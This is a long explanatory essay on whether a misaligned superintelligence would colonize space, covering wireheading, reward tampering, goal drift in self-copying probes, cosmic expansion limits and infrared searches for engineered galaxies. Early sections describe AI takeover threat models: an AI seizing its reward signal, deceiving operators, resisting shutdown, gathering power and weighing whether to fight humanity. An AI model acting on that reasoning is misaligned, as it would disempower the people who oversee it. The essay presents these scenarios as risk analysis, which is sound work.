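Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward for doing well and learns to act in ways that earn more. An AI that came to care about the reward itself might take control of the signal and set it to the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. If the AI could do this on one computer, it would seem to have no use for other galaxies.

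*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses an imaginary device called a delusion box to study the problem. The agent programs the box, which can alter any observation before it reaches the agent. A reinforcement-learning agent would use the box to give itself a constant reward of 1. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result would show itself that result, and one that wanted to predict its inputs would make them predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because inputs it had written itself could teach it nothing about the rest of the world.

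Ring and Orseau work out how sure the reinforcement-learning agent must be that the box exists before it will use it. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it would earn without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that the agent would earn the full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard, who had earlier disputed the smiley-face scenario, points out that Ring and Orseau write their arguments formally but do not give complete proofs.

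In the setup so far, nothing can harm these agents, so they lose nothing by retreating into the box. Ring and Orseau then let the environment change an agent's code. In one simple case, any change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always acts the same way and gets no reward. The optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. It already has the maximum reward, so all it can do is make the reward last. They suggest that the agent that wants to observe a certain result might look for a safe state before using the box, and could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

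Others expect such an AI to be much more aggressive. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent cannot learn from observation whether its goal is the good thing in the world that the reward represents or the sending of the reward itself. It may conclude the latter, which would give it a reason to interfere with how the reward is sent. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of the same argument, says the agent would never stop trying to make its reward more secure. It could always use more energy to protect the signal from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so it would compete with us for all the usable energy on Earth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that even before the AI controlled the signal,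 the mere possibility of doing so later would give it reasons to preserve itself, deceive its operators and gather power.

These arguments give much better reason to expect an AI to disempower people than to expect it to spread through space. People can cut the power to an AI's computer today, but an empty star system a thousand light-years away is no threat to it. Once the AI has disempowered people, it is in much the same position as the AI with one paperclip, because its reward has a maximum, each further safeguard reduces a risk that is already small, and sending out probes creates new risks.

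How far ahead an AI plans also matters. The reinforcement-learning agent in Ring and Orseau's paper has a fixed horizon, beyond which it ignores rewards. An AI with a horizon of a thousand years has no reason to prepare for the death of the Sun, but one with no such limit will eventually need another star, and it might want to occupy the surrounding galaxies before a rival does.

Not every AI would settle for manipulating its own reward signal. Hibbard proposes that an AI should compute its utility from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations. It would then gain nothing by faking an observation, provided its model included the fakery. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that the model has to be accurate, but argues that an agent with a bad model would fail in much simpler ways, just as someone who mistook a pistol for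 a hair dryer might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. If Hibbard's design works, it makes expansion more likely in one respect, because an AI that wants real paperclips can't satisfy itself by changing a number on a computer.

### AIs that break down

*AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, another LessWrong post, suggests that most unfriendly AIs may be unstable. An AI might have a goal that contradicts itself, or one that changes whenever the AI examines it. It might also suffer an ontological crisis, in which it learns that the world is not made of the things its goal refers to and can't work out what to pursue instead. Most such AIs would just crash. But developers would keep adjusting an AI that crashed until it worked, and along the way they might produce one powerful enough to destroy them and still unstable enough to destroy itself.

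An unstable goal would not by itself keep an AI at home. If the goal changed each century, from paperclips to staples to thumbtacks, the AI could still use more matter every time, and the probes it launched in the first century would keep going. It might hesitate to expand only if it foresaw the changes, since it would then be gathering resources for a future self with different goals.

An AI that destroys us without spreading has to fail after it defeats humanity but before a working probe leaves. A commenter objects that even a doomed AI could first launch simple probes that never revise their goals and so never have a crisis. Another participant replies that the AI would probably acquire the means to destroy itself long before it could build such probes. A probe able to colonize the universe might also need to be intelligent enough to fail in the same way as the AI that built it.

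If an AI has a 10% chance of destroying itself each year, it has a 35% chance of lasting ten years and only about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. But a superintelligence may not need ten years to build a probe, and the risk should fall if it learns to repair its own defects. Even if the AI did destroy itself, some of its makers might survive and colonize space from Earth themselves.

### Diminishing returns and cooperation

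Vallstrom thinks superintelligent AIs could be stable and capable yet leave most of their galaxy alone. He argues that extra resources would soon bring them little benefit and that evolution would favour cooperative AIs over callous ones.

He counts returns as diminishing only if the benefit grows more slowly than every root of the resources (the square root, the cube root and so on). A logarithm meets this condition. If the benefit is the base-10 logarithm of the number of stars, an AI that expands from one star to 100 billion, roughly a galaxy, gains 11 units of benefit, the first of them by reaching ten stars. A square root does not meet the condition, and would make 100 billion stars worth about 316,000 times as much as one.

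As evidence of diminishing returns, Vallstrom cites findings that people's well-being rises with the logarithm of their income and that research has become less productive. The well-being findings depend on what humans want, so they are weak evidence about an AI with a very different goal. The original paperclip maximizer, for example, has no diminishing returns.

Even a logarithm never stops rising, so Bostrom's point about probes needing few resources still applies. Vallstrom himself calculates that probes starting near the centre could settle the Milky Way in about 500,000 years, somewhat less than Hart's lowest estimate for the same speed. He adds that colonization can't stay exponential, because every settlement takes up room and new probes have to travel farther to find an empty site. An AI would expand more slowly as a result, but it could still go just as far.

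The case for staying at home therefore depends heavily on cooperation. Vallstrom says that cooperative AIs would need a good reason to do anything with as much impact as building a galaxy-scale civilization. He illustrates the evolutionary pressure to cooperate with hunter-gatherers whose luck varies. Those who share a large catch get help when they later find nothing, while those who keep it all starve. Sharers also give up little, because the last part of a large catch would have done them little good.

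The example depends on neighbours who will one day have food to give back. An AI with no rivals has no such neighbours, and nothing in an empty star system can return a favour or retaliate. If the AI also makes no competing copies of itself, evolution has no population to act on.

Several AIs of similar power would have more reason to cooperate. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes a related point about AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. The lower their chance of victory, the more attractive cooperation becomes relative to fighting. In the logarithmic example, suppose an AI can have a tenth of a galaxy by agreement, or fight for all of it and be left with one star if it loses. The agreement gives it 10 of the 11 units of utility it would get from the whole galaxy, so it should fight only if its chance of winning is above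 91%. If its utility were proportional to the number of stars, it would fight at anything above about 10%. Diminishing returns make this AI far less willing to fight, but it still gets 10 billion stars under the agreement.

### One expansionist among many

Even if most AIs would stay at home for one of these reasons, space could still fill up if many AIs arose in different places and a single one expanded. If N AIs arise and each has an independent chance e of expanding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. When e is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 AIs and more than 99.99% for 1,000. In the discussion under *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a commenter imagines 100,000 AIs and finds it implausible that all of them would fail before launching a probe. For an even chance that none of the 100,000 expands, e would have to be about seven in a million.

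If a common cause keeps the AIs at home, their number matters much less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a cause exists, and that without it each AI has a 2% chance of expanding. Any given AI still has a 1% chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 expands falls to 50%. Vallstrom proposes cooperative pressure as a common cause, but it is a weak candidate because it would have to restrain even an AI with no one to cooperate with. A physical obstacle to interstellar travel would be a better candidate.

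When the argument from numbers works, it helps us predict who will end up with most of the stars, but it is little help in predicting what a typical AI will do. Suppose 999 AIs each keep to one star and the thousandth takes a million. An occupied star picked at random has a 99.9% chance of belonging to the expansionist, even though 99.9% of the AIs stayed at home. The first superintelligence built on Earth would be one AI, and with no other information, we should give it a one in a thousand chance of being the expansionist. Adding more AIs in other galaxies would not change that estimate, which we could improve only by learning what goal the AI had and how it was likely to fail.

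However, the argument can apply to the Earth over a longer period. If the first superintelligence makes its paperclip and switches itself off, any people who survive can build another. If one new AI is built every century and each has a 1% chance of expanding, the chance that at least one expands reaches 63% after 10,000 years. An AI that stays at home prevents expansion from Earth only if it also stops anyone else from leaving. An AI that guards its own reward would have a motive to do so, because a rival could threaten the signal, but an AI that only wanted a paperclip by a deadline that has passed would have no such motive.

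## How far an AI could spread, and whether its copies would stay the same

An AI with a reason to leave Earth would also need machines that could cross the space between galaxies, stop at the other end and build more of themselves. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out in detail what this would take for human and alien civilizations, and its calculations apply equally well to an AI.

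Nobody today can build most of the machines the paper describes. Its designs are meant to be compatible with known physics and within plausible reach of a later civilization. The paper assumes that people will eventually learn to copy or control anything that happens in nature, and that machines can automate any task that anyone can perform. If the second assumption is right, the size of a job is much less of an obstacle, because machines can build more machines to do it.

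### Taking Mercury apart

The launches need a great deal of energy, and the Sun is the obvious source. Armstrong and Sandberg propose dismantling Mercury and turning half of it into mirrors that orbit the Sun at about Mercury's present distance and focus sunlight on engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere of that radius, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which is more than a mirror needs.

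The work goes quickly because each batch of collectors powers the digging for the next. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, that half the material is usable, and that turning rock into a working collector in orbit takes five years. One square kilometre of collectors can then lift about 33 kilograms a second, which over five years is enough for about 670 more square kilometres. Multiplying the area by 670 every five years would cover the full sphere, 42 million billion square kilometres, in six rounds, or about 30 years. Their fuller calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet disappearing in the last four years.

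Errors in these inputs make little difference. If each square kilometre yielded only 67 more every five years, the work would still take less than 50 years. It matters much more whether machines can mine, refine, build and repair on Mercury with no help from people. NASA had a design for a self-copying lunar factory in 1980, but nobody has built one.

### Probes that can stop

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, the part that copies itself after it arrives, from the probe, which is the replicator plus the rocket that slows it down. They give the replicator a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, by analogy with living things. The bacterium E. coli copies itself and weighs less than a trillionth of a gram. A one-gram acorn builds an oak, which makes more acorns. The replicator's memory would also fit, since they cite an estimate that all the data in the human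 world could be stored in less than three grams of DNA.

Life shows that small things can copy themselves and build large ones, but an acorn has soil, water and air to draw on. Its example doesn't show that a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid and build an industry that can dismantle planets. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore have a fallback figure of 500 tonnes, from a cautious design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

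A launcher that stays at home, such as an electromagnetic gun, would accelerate the probe, so the probe would need fuel only to stop. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at a fraction u of the speed of light c, and its mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns fuel, its speed changes by c × tanh(u × ln(m₀/m₁)). The mass at launch therefore grows exponentially with the speed the probe has to lose. For a fission rocket, u is about 0.04, so a probe would need a launch mass of 31 tonnes to stop 30 grams from half the speed of light, and 32 million tonnes to stop them from 80% of it. This is why Armstrong and Sandberg use a different kind of rocket for each speed.

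The equation is standard physics, but the result depends heavily on the engine. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the rocket extracts 90% of the energy that fission could release from its uranium, a figure they describe as somewhat arbitrary. At 50%, the same equation gives a probe of about 3,500 tonnes. On the other hand, they leave out magnetic sails, which would brake against a galaxy's magnetic field without using fuel.

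Dust could also destroy a probe. At 99% of light speed, hitting a speck that weighs about a billionth of a gram releases as much energy as a grenade, which is the most Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe can survive. If a probe with cross-section A travels a distance d through space with ρ dangerous specks per unit of volume, it will hit an average of dAρ of them. Its chance of hitting none is e^(−dAρ), so the sender must launch e^(dAρ) probes for each one it wants to arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate this number at 31 for the longest journeys at 99% of light speed and at less than two for the slower probes, and they round these up to 40 and two.

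Because the formula is exponential, ten times as much dust would raise the number of probes needed from 31 to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg say this would make it hard to leave the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity binds to ours. But by their formula, a journey a tenth as long through that dust would still need only 31 probes. Their assumed cross-section of one square centimetre is a worse problem. The fission probe carries about 35 tonnes of fuel and equipment, and a rod that thin would be 18 kilometres long even if it were solid uranium. A thicker probe would need good shielding, many more launches or shorter journeys.

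The table gives their results for the 30-gram replicator. The last column shows how long the collectors around the Sun would take to supply the energy for all the launches, including the spare probes, if the launchers were 50% efficient.

| Launch speed | Rocket used to stop | Mass of probe | Farthest reach (comoving) | Bright galaxies in reach | Energy collected in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
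| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

With the 500-tonne replicator, the times rise to roughly 900 to 11,400 years. That is still far shorter than the journeys, which take millions of years, so the energy argument holds for a heavy replicator too.

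Armstrong and Sandberg take the Sun's output, the mass of Mercury and the energy of a moving probe from known physics, but they assume that the self-copying industry, rocket engines and launchers can be built, and that a probe will still work after billions of years in flight. They regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest. I would add the replicator, because every later stage needs one that works without help.

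### The limit set by cosmic acceleration

Even with perfect engineering, an AI could not reach most visible galaxies, because the expansion of space is speeding up. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) uses the standard cosmological model to calculate how far anything leaving Earth now could get.

Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t relative to today. In a short time dt, a probe moving at speed v relative to the galaxies around it covers a comoving distance (distance measured at today's scale) of v dt/a(t), because each light-year of today's space has stretched to a(t) light-years. Its total reach is the integral of v/a(t) over all future time.

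The total comoving distance that light can cover from now on is finite. In the far future, distances between galaxies will double about every 12 billion years. If they were already doubling at that rate, light would cover 8.7 billion comoving light-years in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and so on, never getting beyond 17.3 billion. Space is currently expanding a little faster than that, so Ord's full calculation gives a smaller limit of 16.5 billion light-years. The sphere within that limit contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe.

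Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, uses slightly different measurements and puts the limit on distance at about 16.7 billion light-years. He models an expanding civilization as a sphere whose edge moves at a constant speed past the local galaxies, and he counts a carelessly designed superintelligence among the things that could start one. Distance is proportional to speed, so an AI that expands at half the speed of light reaches half as far, or 8.35 billion light-years. Volume is proportional to the cube of distance, so this AI reaches one eighth of the maximum volume, or about 2.5 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, it reaches a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies.

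Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, also launched at half of light speed, reach only 4.0 billion light-years because they coast. A coasting probe loses momentum as space expands, so one launched at 50% of light speed slows to about 28% by the time distances have doubled. Olson's sphere keeps its speed because each newly settled galaxy launches new probes at full speed. This method fills about nine times the volume, and its shorter journeys reduce the danger from dust, but it needs many more generations of copies.

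An AI would have plenty of time to prepare. Ord calculates that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of a million years loses 0.02%, and a billion years about 20%. Spending a thousand years testing its probes would therefore be worthwhile if that raised the AI's chance of success by more than one part in 5 million.

All these limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. In 2021 the best estimates put w within about 10% of −1. Ord explains that any value between −1 and −1/3 would still limit the number of galaxies in reach. Above −1/3 there would be no limit, and below −1 the expansion would eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart.

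### Copying a goal without errors

The share of an AI's copies that keep its original goal depends on how many generations of copying there are and how often a copy goes wrong. A relay that crosses 8.35 billion light-years in hops of 100 million light-years takes about 84 hops. If each hop carries a 1% chance that the new copy's goal differs from its parent's, only 43% of the lines of copies that reach the edge still have the original goal. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs about two stages of copying to reach every star, so 98% would keep the goal at the same error rate.

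Storage errors are the easier part of keeping the copies the same. Suppose the AI's instructions take up 10¹⁵ bits, roughly the 100 terabytes that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for a human brain, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. A probe could keep 13 copies of the instructions and reset every bit to the majority value once a year. A bit would then be reset to the wrong value only if at least seven of its copies flipped in the same year, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁹. With one such store in each of 20 billion galaxies for 10 billion years, there is about a one in 3,000 chance that even one bit is ever reset to the wrong value. At the density of DNA, the 13 copies would weigh 14 millionths of a gram.

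The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently and that a system keeps running to compare them. A burst of radiation could damage all 13 copies at once, and a probe that shut down completely during a journey of millions of years could not correct errors. These are shielding and maintenance problems, though, and extra copies in separate probes would help with both.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals exactly, and to set up AI-run institutions that would competently pursue those goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They claim that someone who wanted to do this could, and Bostrom's argument that an AI would try to protect its goal gives a reason why an AI would want to.

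The case that copies would keep the original's goal is strongest if the goal sits in a separate file that the rest of the AI consults. In today's neural networks, the same billions of numbers store both what the system knows and any goals it has, and further training changes both. Such an AI could send out frozen copies, which would not drift but could not learn from what they found. Or it could let the copies learn and have each carry a frozen original to examine it from time to time. The original might notice that a copy had started making staples instead of paperclips, but it would find it harder to judge a successor that had redesigned itself and reasoned in ways the original could not follow.

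Copies with identical instructions can also come into conflict. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist has no reason to fight a perfect copy of itself. But if it wants to keep its own reward signal at the maximum, each copy will want the same for its own signal, and two copies may compete for the same star.

### Losing touch

*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) shows that an AI at its starting point could not find and correct copies that had changed in most of its territory.

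He treats the maximum reach of light, about 16.6 billion light-years, as a limit shared by travel and signals. A probe that travels a distance R at a fraction v of light speed uses R/v of this limit, since light would travel R/v in the same time. Each signal between the new colony and home uses another R. If there is time for exactly n signals, R/v + nR equals the limit, and the share of the final volume within distance R is 1/(1 + vn)³.

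If an AI expands at half the speed of light, colonies in only 30% of the volume it finally occupies can ever send a signal home, and colonies in only one eighth can send a signal and get an answer. The share that can never report back grows with speed, passing half at about 26% of light speed and approaching seven eighths near light speed. The AI at home could still broadcast instructions outwards for a time, but it would never learn whether the distant colonies had followed them.

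This result also limits Bostrom's argument that an AI concerned only with its home planet would keep expanding to gain more computers and stronger defences. Olson points out that a colony has no value to such an AI if it can't send a signal home. It can't help defend the planet, because a rival passing through it couldn't reach home either. If the AI expands at half the speed of light, it should stop at about 5.5 billion light-years and leave unoccupied 70% of the volume it could have reached.

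Neighbouring colonies could still communicate. By Olson's estimate, our galaxy could exchange about 2,770 successive signals with NGC 300, a galaxy 6 million light-years away, before the expansion of the universe cut them off. Colonies could therefore compare their instructions and correct a copy that differed from the rest. But if a mistake occurred early, in a probe that founded thousands of colonies, all the neighbours would have inherited it, and comparing instructions would not reveal it.

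### Selection for speed

Copying errors could change the AI's copies in a consistent direction, because in Hanson's race to colonize space, selection would favour altered copies that spread faster. Suppose one line of probes travels at 50% of light speed and an altered line at 51%. Over a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space, the altered line arrives 39 million years earlier. It takes the empty galaxies first, and its descendants make up a growing share of the frontier.

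Armstrong and Sandberg reply that their own plan has too few generations for this kind of evolution. That is a good reply for direct flights, but not for an 84-hop relay. Their energy figures suggest another reply that covers both. If a colony can power its launches with a few hours of its star's light, a paperclip maximizer can send out its probes first and make paperclips afterwards. A lineage that did nothing but spread would have almost no advantage over it. Selection would then favour better engines and quicker launches, but would barely act on what the colonists did with their galaxies after launch.

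With almost no selection for or against them, accidental changes of purpose would persist. Olson (2017) assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, because probes would multiply through a galaxy faster than rivals could cross from the next one. If he is right, altered copies would hold separate territories and fight little. If later arrivals could win, neighbors would fight wars along their borders, and the lineages that devoted the most resources to weapons would survive.

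### Whether any mind stays unified

A December 2023 essay in Palladium argues against the idea of a single lasting agent. On this account, a powerful agent changes the world until its own concepts no longer fit, as Americans have found with the eighteenth-century idea of liberty. The agent must also divide its work among parts, which develop their own interests, as armies, industries and intelligence agencies do within a state. These parts cooperate against an outside threat, but once the agent has conquered everything, no such threat remains and they turn on each other. The essay adds that theorems such as Gödel's, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself, suggest that the difficulty is fundamental, and that years of research have not produced a design for a provably stable agent.

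The point about parts is the most persuasive. A civilization spread over billions of galaxies would have to act through local agents, and Olson's result means most of them could never answer to the centre. But the evidence comes from human minds and human states, which cannot restore themselves from exact backups or check that a subordinate's goals exactly match their own. The point about concepts applies better to a goal like liberty than to one like making paperclips, and hardly at all to a goal that specifies one arrangement of atoms.

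The theorems prove less than the essay's argument requires, because a system may keep its goal even if it can't prove that it will, just as a file can stay unchanged without any proof that it will. The theorems matter more for an AI that redesigns itself and wants a guarantee that its successor will keep its goal. For such an AI, the Palladium essay gives a fair reason to doubt that goals would last for billions of years, but not to think it impossible.

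### Occupation without uniformity

The claim that an AI would occupy space is better supported than the claim that it would tile space uniformly. Tiling requires everything that occupation does, and also requires the copies to keep the same goal, so it can't be more likely. It may be much less likely, because changes in the copies that would prevent uniform tiling often wouldn't stop them from expanding.

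If some copies lost all interest in spreading, others could still settle the galaxies they left empty, because each settled galaxy sends probes to many others. If ten colonies are in range of an empty galaxy and each has an independent 20% chance of having lost interest, the chance that none of them sends a probe is about one in 10 million. These failures would also do little to reduce uniformity, since a copy that has stopped expanding founds no further colonies to inherit the change.

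Copies that change their goal and keep expanding would make the colonies less uniform, because every colony they found inherits the change. Olson notes that expansion continues despite such changes as long as each colony sees some value in settling the next galaxy. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that most altered goals would still give a colony a reason to do so. So the more confident we are that very different goals all favour expansion, the less we can count on altered copies to stop spreading.

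An AI would be most likely to tile the universe if it had a simple goal stored in a separate file and sent frozen copies directly to their destinations. An AI that keeps learning and spreads by relay would be more likely to leave copies that differ from place to place.

Even perfectly faithful copies might leave most matter unchanged. According to Ord, 98% of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be impossible to gather. An AI that wanted to compute as much as possible might also wait, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature and the universe is cooling. Ord estimates that in 500 billion years the same energy could in principle do a trillion times as much computing. However, hardware may not work at such temperatures, and other researchers have questioned the benefit of waiting. An AI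 that did wait could hold billions of galaxies for longer than the present age of the universe while building very little in them.

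## What an expanding AI would look like, and what surveys have found

An AI that used the energy of its galaxies, rather than saving it for a colder universe, would be easy to detect. Machines turn the energy they use into heat, which they must shed to keep working. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilization that captured much of its star's light would glow in the infrared. Astronomers call any large set of collectors around a star a Dyson sphere, even if it is a swarm of separate mirrors like the one Armstrong and Sandberg describe building from Mercury. On the scale that Nikolai Kardashev published in 1964, a civilization that uses the power of a whole galaxy is Type III.

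### Heat, dimming and borders

If an AI captured a quarter of the starlight in a galaxy, the galaxy's visible and ultraviolet light would fall by about a quarter, and its infrared light would rise by the same amount of energy. Collectors at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, shine most strongly at about 10 micrometres, some twenty times the wavelength of visible light. Astronomers can therefore search for galaxies that are too dim for their mass or too bright in the infrared. But dust also absorbs starlight and gives off infrared, and galaxies that are forming stars or have a black hole feeding at the centre contain a lot of dust.

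An AI that spread between galaxies would also alter whole regions of space. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) calculates how such a region would look from Earth. Let R be the comoving distance to the AI's starting point, X the comoving distance light could have covered since the AI set out, and v the AI's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. We would see the far side of the region at an earlier stage of expansion than the near side, because its light takes longer to reach us. The near edge would appear at a distance of (R − vX)/(1 − v) and the far edge at (R + vX)/(1 + v).

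Suppose an AI started 2 billion light-years away, long enough ago for light to have traveled 3 billion light-years since, and spreads at half the speed of light. We would see altered galaxies from 1 billion to 2.3 billion light-years away, across 2.6% of the sky, or about 5,000 times the area of the full Moon. The front would now be only half a billion light-years from us.

The region's border would be sharp, because the AI would fill each galaxy in far less time than the region took to grow. Dust and black holes would not produce such a border, so it would be better evidence of an AI than any single odd galaxy. The AI would also be easier to detect if it did not run on starlight. Olson mentions machines powered by tiny artificial black holes, which could add a great deal of heat to a galaxy while leaving its visible light unchanged.

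### How many should be visible

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, give formulas for how many expanding civilizations we should see and how much of space they should have left empty. The formulas assume that these civilizations start at random places, independently of each other, and all spread at the same speed.

If expanding AIs started at some moment in the past and light has travelled a distance X since then, we can have received light only from those that started within X of us. Probes moving at a fraction v of the speed of light have travelled vX, so the probes of any AI that started within vX of us would already be here. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the sphere of radius vX takes up a share v³ of the sphere of radius X. From an Earth that no probes have reached, we could see only the AIs in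 the remaining share, 1 − v³.

To get the total, Olson and Ord add up the larger spheres for every moment in the past, with less weight on times when fewer Earth-like planets were old enough to have produced intelligent life. The sum, s, is about 1,268 in units of cubic billion light-years times billions of years. Let α be the number of origins per cubic billion light-years per billion years, at the time in cosmic history when they are most frequent. Then:

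- the expected number visible is α(1 − v³)s;
- the expected number that would have arrived here is αv³s;
- the share of space still empty is exp(−αv³s), the chance that a random place has had no arrivals.

The next table uses α = 0.001, which by Ord's count of galaxies is about one origin per billion years among a billion galaxies. The warning is the time between when the first light from the starting point arrives and when the front arrives, ignoring the expansion of space.

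| Speed (share of light speed) | Expected number visible | Chance that none is visible | Space still empty | Warning from a start 1 billion light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 28% | 99.9% | 9 billion years |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 33% | 85% | 1 billion years |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 71% | 40% | 110 million years |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 96% | 29% | 10 million years |

The faster civilizations expand, the less warning others get before they arrive, and the fewer can be seen. When civilizations expanding at 90% of light speed have taken 60% of space, observers in the empty part have a 71% chance of seeing none of them. Our being in the empty part does not change the number we should expect to see, because civilizations arise independently and any we could see began too far away to have reached us yet.

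If origins were ten times as common and the AIs expanded at half the speed of light, we should see about 11 of them. A complete survey that found none would be very strong evidence against that rate. Olson expects better technology to make an AI both faster and more conspicuous, so the most powerful AIs would be the easiest to recognize, but their speed would also make them the least likely to be in view.

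### Searches for altered galaxies

Annis published the first limit on waste heat from other galaxies in 1999, by looking for galaxies that were dimmer than expected. Spiral galaxies that rotate faster are usually brighter, a pattern called the Tully–Fisher relation. Covering a galaxy's stars with energy collectors would dim it without slowing its rotation. This test works whatever the temperature of the collectors. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) report in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* that searches in the period of Annis's work could set limits only on galaxies that had lost 50 to 80% of their starlight. Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2015), in *Extragalactic SETI*, also applied the Tully–Fisher relation to disk galaxies.

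In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith, Wright and colleagues searched about 100,000 extended sources mapped by WISE, a NASA infrared satellite, for galaxies with the colours of waste heat. They found some unusual galaxies, including red spirals that form few stars, but no obvious Type III civilization. They could only rule out civilizations that turn more than around 50 to 80% of a galaxy's starlight into waste heat, because ordinary dusty galaxies have similar colours.

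Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, considered the extreme case of a civilization that hides its whole galaxy behind an opaque screen barely warmer than the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Heat engines are most efficient when they release their waste heat at about that temperature, and the galaxy would be a bright source of microwaves. Lacki found no source with the right spectrum in the Planck satellite's catalogue. Curtis and colleagues say this result covers about 3 million galaxies and extends to about 2.3 billion light-years for galaxies like the Milky Way.

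Lacki's evidence is too limited to support his conclusion that Type III societies are so rare that they basically do not exist in the observable universe. His own search could detect only completely enclosed, very cold galaxies, and the earlier searches he also relied on could detect enclosure only if at least half the starlight was missing. Lacki pointed out in 2019 that a galaxy's few brightest stars produce most of its light, while its small stars are far more numerous and last much longer. An AI that wanted a lasting supply of energy might enclose only the small stars, which would change the galaxy's colours but leave most of its light unblocked.

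Two searches from 2026 are more sensitive. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) calculated the most waste heat that each of 19,617 nearby galaxies could contain if all its light at 12 or 22 micrometres came from machines. For collectors at 300 kelvin, the typical upper limit was 1.8% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They conclude with 95% confidence that no more than one nearby galaxy in about 6,200 produces waste heat equal to 21% or more of that starlight. This follows from a standard rule that if a share f of galaxies were altered, the chance of finding none among N would be about exp(−fN), which is below 5% once f exceeds 3/N.

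Curtis and colleagues object that Huang and colleagues had already removed the galaxies with the colours of intense star formation or a feeding black hole, which an engineered galaxy would probably share. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but say the limit hardly changes if they leave those galaxies in. This does not answer the objection, because a galaxy brighter in the infrared than the threshold does not count towards N in either case, so the calculation can't rule out that it was engineered.

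Curtis and colleagues kept such galaxies in their sample of 129. They fitted each galaxy's light in 24 bands, from the ultraviolet to the infrared, with a model of its stars, dust and central black hole. Then they checked whether adding a Dyson swarm improved the fit enough to justify two more unknowns, the share of starlight captured and the temperature of the collectors. They measured the method's sensitivity by adding artificial swarms to the data, creating 1,419 test cases. In elliptical galaxies, they detected half of the swarms that captured 4 to 5% of the starlight. In dusty spirals, swarms had to capture about 20% to be detected as often.

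The light from all 129 real galaxies could be explained without a swarm. Because the sample is small, this shows only that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that capture 25% of their light, and fewer than 14.6% have swarms that capture 5%. The method is also weak where a black hole heats a lot of dust. For the galaxy M77, fitting the model with a swarm gave a captured share of 18%, which fell to 10% when Curtis and colleagues left out the bright centre. Checking whether the light of nearby gas is reddened could help in such cases, because dust that glows in the infrared should redden it, while a swarm need not.

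Others have searched for radio signals. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, a 2025 paper on radio beacons, estimates that at most about one in a million moderately large galaxies has a beacon that uses power on the scale of a galaxy. This is a strict limit on broadcasters, but an AI that only wanted paperclips would have little reason to broadcast.

### How many expanding AIs these surveys could have caught

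Olson and Ord do not determine what share of the visible expanding civilizations existing surveys should have noticed. Olson's geometry gives a rough upper limit on that share. A survey that reaches distance D can include altered galaxies only if the near edge of their region is closer than D, which requires R < vX + (1 − v)D.

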